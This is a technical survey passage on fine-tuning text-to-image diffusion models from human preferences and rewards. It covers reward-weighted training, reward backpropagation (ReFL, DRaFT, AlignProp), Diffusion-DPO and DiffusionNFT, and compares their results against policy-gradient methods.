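In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues followed the OpenAI pipeline without the reinforcement learning. They wrote roughly 2,700 simple prompts that specify a colour, a number of objects or a background, such as "Two green dogs on the table", and generated about 27,500 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Labellers marked each image good or bad instead of comparing images. They approved 70% of the images for colour prompts but only 34% for counting prompts.

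The reward model is a small network on top of CLIP, trained to predict these labels, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Lee and colleagues also trained it to match good images to their prompts. For a good image of a red dog, for example, it had to pick "red dog" from a list that included "blue dog" and "green dog". This extra training made it more accurate on new images and prompts.

They then trained the generator with the loss

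average over generated images of [ −r(x, c) × log p(x | c) ] + β × average over pretraining images of [ −log p(x | c) ]

where x is the image, c the prompt and r the reward. The first part is ordinary training with weights, so an image that scores 0.9 counts three times as much as one that scores 0.3. The second part mixes in pretraining images, as InstructGPT's training mixed in pretraining text.

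This mixing mattered a great deal. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, and lower is better:

| Images used for training | Average reward | FID |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 0.43 | 13.97 |
| labelled images only | 0.69 | 26.59 |
| plus unlabelled generated images | 0.79 | 21.02 |
| plus pretraining images | 0.79 | 16.76 |

Nine people then compared each pair of image sets, one from the tuned model and one from the original. In 50% of cases, at least seven of the nine thought the tuned model's images matched the prompt better. Image quality suffered slightly, with at least seven preferring the original model's images in 15% of cases and the tuned model's in 10%.

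Using the same reward model simply to select images did almost as well as fine-tuning. When the researchers generated 16 images per prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest scores, the selected images won clearly on prompt match in 46% of cases, with no loss of quality. Against these selected images, the tuned model won on prompt match by 20% to 10% but lost on quality by 3% to 20%. The main argument for fine-tuning was therefore efficiency, since selection requires generating four times as many images every time someone uses the model.

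### Why the weighting is only approximate

If weighted training minimises the average of −w(x) × log p(x) over the reference model's images, the best policy is the reference distribution multiplied by w and rescaled. With w = exp(r/β), this is the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective, so a model could in principle reach that optimum by imitation alone.

The difficulty is that nobody can compute log p(x) for a diffusion model. To train one, developers add noise to an image and measure the denoising error, which is the squared difference between the noise they added and the noise the network predicts. With suitable weights for each noise level,

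−log p(x) ≤ weighted sum of denoising errors + a constant

Lowering the denoising errors on a good image lowers an upper bound on −log p(x), but the true value may be some way below that bound. The usual training loss also weights these errors differently from the sum that gives the bound. Black and colleagues conclude that weighting the diffusion loss by reward maximises the reward only very approximately.

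The bound is also one-sided, so raising the errors on a bad image raises the bound without guaranteeing that the image becomes less likely. Reward-weighted methods avoid this problem by using only weights of zero or more, so a bad image can be left out of training, but the model is never pushed away from it. In the simplest case, the weights are all 0 or 1, which amounts to selecting the training images. Fan and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's developers had already used the aesthetic predictor this way, to filter low-quality images out of the model's training data.

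When the reward is used as the training weight, adding a constant to every reward changes the optimal model, unlike in the KL-penalised objective. For example, adding 1 to scores of 0.9 and 0.3 reduces the ratio between their weights from 3 to about 1.5. Fan and colleagues show that adding a constant acts as a form of KL regularisation, because it brings training closer to plain imitation of the original model's images. In their tests, directly penalising differences between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions preserved visual quality better.

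### Passing the reward's gradient into the generator

A small change to a language model's weights usually leaves a sampled summary, and therefore its score, unchanged. Occasionally a word changes and the score jumps. In both cases, the score provides no useful gradient for updating the weights.

An image changes smoothly. Once the random noise is fixed, the generator turns it into a picture through a long series of differentiable calculations, so a small change to one weight shifts the pixels slightly. If the reward model is also a neural network, its score shifts slightly too, and the chain rule gives

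effect of a weight on the score = effect of the image on the score × effect of the weight on the image

summed over all the numbers in the image. A policy gradient learns from a single score for the whole picture, while this gradient indicates how every part of the picture should change to raise the score.

It requires a differentiable reward. PickScore qualifies, and so does an object detector's confidence, but the number of objects a detector finds does not. Three methods differ mainly in how far back through the denoising steps they follow the gradient:

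| Method | What it scores | Steps the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | a finished image predicted in one jump from a late step | that one prediction |
| DRaFT | the actual finished image | all of them, or only the last K |
| AlignProp | the actual finished image | a random number, from 0 to 50 |

Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL together with their scorer, ImageReward. Clark, Vicol and colleagues developed DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues developed AlignProp in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023).

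Following the gradient through every step takes a lot of memory, because the computer must store the network's intermediate results from each one. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 gigabytes for one image, so 50 steps would take about a terabyte. Training only a small set of added weights, known as LoRA, halves this. Storing only some of the intermediate results and recalculating the rest when needed reduces it to 15 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU, but roughly doubles the computation per training step.

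Clark and colleagues found that the long chain also made gradients grow explosively as they passed through more steps. Computing the gradient through only the last step gave the best reward for the computation used. This still changed the whole image, because the same added weights act at every denoising step. They improved the gradient estimate by adding noise to the finished image two separate times and averaging the results, which made training about twice as fast for roughly 10% more computation per update.

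Prabhudesai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the number of steps. With Human Preference Score v2 as the reward, following one step gave an average score of 2.91, ten steps gave 3.14, and a random number of steps gave 3.30. But following all the steps every time made the model collapse within two passes through the training prompts and then draw the same image for every prompt. The two teams' results may differ because they handled large gradients differently. Clark and colleagues found that limiting the gradient's size helped with long chains, though it did not close the gap.

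### Exposure to the reward model's errors

A method that trains a generator using the reward model's gradient can also teach it to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by training a generator to produce images that a classifier would label as a cat when the prompt asked for a mouse. The resulting animals kept the shape of a mouse but had cat-like textures, and the classifier labeled them as cats.

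Ordinary preference rewards led to milder versions of the same problem. Training on the aesthetic predictor improved the images at first, but they then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. A model trained on several preference scorers together drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly almost every time, compared with less than half the time for the original model, but it sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple style.

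Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty and early stopping to prevent this, but multiplying the added weights by a number below 1 after training worked best. This moves the model part of the way back to the original. A developer can choose the number by looking at the images, but must retrain the model to change a KL coefficient.

### Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO, introduced by Wallace and colleagues, learns directly from stored comparisons and needs no reward model. The DPO loss needs the log-ratio log(p(x) / p_ref(x)) for each output, which is infeasible to compute for an image. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) describe how Diffusion-DPO gets round this:

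1. It compares whole denoising trajectories instead of finished images, so the log-ratio becomes a sum over steps.
2. Nobody knows which trajectory would have led to a stored image. The method therefore adds noise to the image and treats the result as an earlier point on the trajectory.
3. The DPO loss is a convex function, so its value at an average over steps is no higher than the average of its values at each step. This is Jensen's inequality, and it lets training work on one random step at a time while lowering an upper bound on the loss.
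4. At a single step, the log-ratio reduces to a difference between two denoising errors.

The second step is an approximation, so the final loss is not a strict bound on the original one. *ColorFLUX* (2026), which uses the method to colourise old photographs, gives it as

loss = −log logistic( −(β/2) × [ (E(A) − E_ref(A)) − (E(B) − E_ref(B)) ] )

where A is the preferred image, B the rejected one, E the denoising error of the model in training and E_ref that of the reference model. For flow-matching models, the error in the predicted velocity replaces the error in the predicted noise.

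Suppose β is 100, and training has lowered the error on the preferred image by 0.01 and raised it on the rejected one by the same amount. The expression in square brackets is −0.02, so the model in effect predicts a 73% chance that people prefer A.

The strongest argument for Diffusion-DPO is that training takes little compute. Each pair requires four predictions, one from each model for each image, and no image generation, whereas Flow-GRPO runs 240 denoising steps to generate one group of images. Diffusion-DPO can also use existing datasets such as Pick-a-Pic, and it doesn't need the preference to be differentiable.

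It shares DPO's main weakness, that the loss can fall while the model gets worse on both outputs. If the error rises by 0.01 on the preferred image and by 0.03 on the rejected one, the loss is the same as in the example above. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that the updates for the two images are misaligned and that this varies between noise levels, so raising the error on the rejected image can interfere with lowering it on the preferred one. Because the bound is one-sided, a higher error on the rejected image also does not guarantee that the model will generate it less often.

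Like other methods that train on fixed data, Diffusion-DPO never tests the model's new images. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses the same substitute for the log-ratio as Diffusion-DPO but learns from lists of images and their reward scores, which contain more information than a single choice between two images.

### Learning from good and bad images together

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the ordinary training loss to images the model generates during training. The method is still online reinforcement learning, because the model learns from the scores those images receive. But it trains by adding noise to finished images, and never calculates the probability of a denoising step.

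For each prompt, the current model generates 24 images. The method converts each score to a number r between 0 and 1. An image with the group's average score gets 0.5, and one far above or below the average gets 1 or 0. It then adds noise to the image and minimises

r × ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) × ‖v⁻ − v‖²

Here v is the true velocity for the noised image, and v⁺ and v⁻ are two mixtures of the old model's prediction and the new one's:

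v⁺ = (1 − β) × old + β × new

v⁻ = (1 + β) × old − β × new

With β = 1, v⁺ is simply the new prediction, and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of the old prediction.

Suppose velocity is a single number and the old model predicts 0.50. A good image, with r = 1, has a true velocity of 0.60, so the loss pulls the new prediction towards 0.60. A bad image, with r = 0, has a true velocity of 0.40. The loss pulls the new prediction's reflection about 0.50 towards 0.40, which also moves the new prediction itself towards 0.60. An average image, with r = 0.5, leaves the prediction at 0.50 whatever the image's true velocity is.

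Bad images therefore help set the direction of learning. The method fits them with the mirrored prediction instead of simply increasing the error on them. Zheng and colleagues found the bad images essential, because rewards collapsed almost immediately when they trained only on good ones. They point out that training only on good outputs is a strong baseline for language models, and the reason for the difference is not clear. Lee and colleagues avoided collapse with positive weights alone, but they trained on a fixed set of images and mixed in pretraining data.

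Because the method works from finished images, the sampler needs no added randomness, and the training images can come from the faster and cleaner deterministic samplers that flow-matching models normally use. The method also doesn't have to store trajectories, and the reward can be a program or any other black box. It also drops guidance, which normally requires a second prediction at every denoising step. Dropping guidance makes the starting model much worse, but training quickly makes up for it.

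With this method, learning is fast at first but can end in collapse if the latest version of the model always generates the images. Zheng and colleagues therefore generate them with a moving average of recent versions, which changes more gradually. Like PPO's clipping, this limits how fast the model changes but does not replace the KL penalty. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity over an interval.

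### Comparisons with policy gradients

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, a version of weighted training that generates new images in every round. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached clearly higher rewards on all three tasks (small files, large files and aesthetic quality). Using exponential weights or weights of 0 and 1 in the regression made little difference. Both methods trained on fresh images, so that can't explain DDPO's advantage. The likely reason is that reward-weighted regression relies on an approximate likelihood.

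Fan and colleagues compared their policy-gradient method, DPOK, with weighted supervised fine-tuning. They trained a separate model for each of four prompts, using 20,000 images for each method and KL regularisation in both. Eight people judged 160 images from each method, in sets of four. On average, the judges preferred DPOK's images for both prompt match and quality, and the supervised models often produced oversaturated colours. The human judgements make this useful evidence, but the comparison covered only four prompts. The supervised method also learned only from images made by the original model, so the benefit of policy gradients can't be separated from the benefit of fresh images.

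Prabhudesai and colleagues later tested both approaches alongside AlignProp. These are the average scores on prompts outside the training set, after 100 passes through the training prompts:

| Method | Aesthetic predictor, new animals | Human Preference Score v2, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.64 | 2.86 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| DDPO | 6.82 | 2.93 |
| AlignProp | 8.71 | 3.32 |

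They had no stake in whether DDPO beat reward-weighted regression, so their results give some independent support to Black and colleagues. That support covers only the aesthetic reward, because the two methods performed almost equally on the preference score.

Training with gradients from the reward model gave by far the largest gains in speed. On the same four GPUs, AlignProp reached a preference score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Black and colleagues reran DDPO, their own method, for that comparison because the code behind their published results had a bug. The corrected version reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images.

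These speeds measure how efficiently a method raises the score it trains on, and a faster optimiser can also reach over-optimisation sooner. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare images, collecting 500 responses for each question. The models in this test had trained on the preference score:

| AlignProp compared with | Preferred AlignProp for image quality | Preferred AlignProp for match to the prompt |
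|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

So at this stage of training, AlignProp's higher scores did correspond to images that people liked better.

For DiffusionNFT, the comparison is with Flow-GRPO, a much stronger policy-gradient method than DDPO. When Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one reward at a time, their method was 3 to 25 times faster in actual running time across four tasks. On GenEval it reached 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. They also trained one model on five rewards together, and compared it with the released Flow-GRPO models:

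| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
| Original, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on text rendering | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 5.90 | 1.29 |
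| DiffusionNFT, trained on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 6.01 | 1.49 |

None of the models trained on the last two measures, so gains on them are better evidence of general improvement, although ImageReward and PickScore measure similar things. The table doesn't show how Flow-GRPO would have done with the same five rewards. Some of the time saved may also come from dropping guidance, and a policy-gradient method might be able to drop it too. The study includes only automatic scores, with no human evaluation.

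In each of these comparisons, the team that ran the test had developed the winning method. Teams know best how to tune their own methods, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The 200-fold and 25-fold speedups over DDPO also date from 2023, before Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO made policy gradients more effective.

Researchers still use policy gradients. In their survey of GRPO for generation models, Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers that have followed Flow-GRPO since mid-2025. One reason may be that policy gradients can use object counts and text checks as rewards, which ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp cannot do directly. DiffusionNFT can also use these rewards, which makes it the most direct competitor to policy gradients. The six teams whose experiments appear here all used versions of Stable Diffusion, so their results are not evidence of which methods commercial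 developers use.
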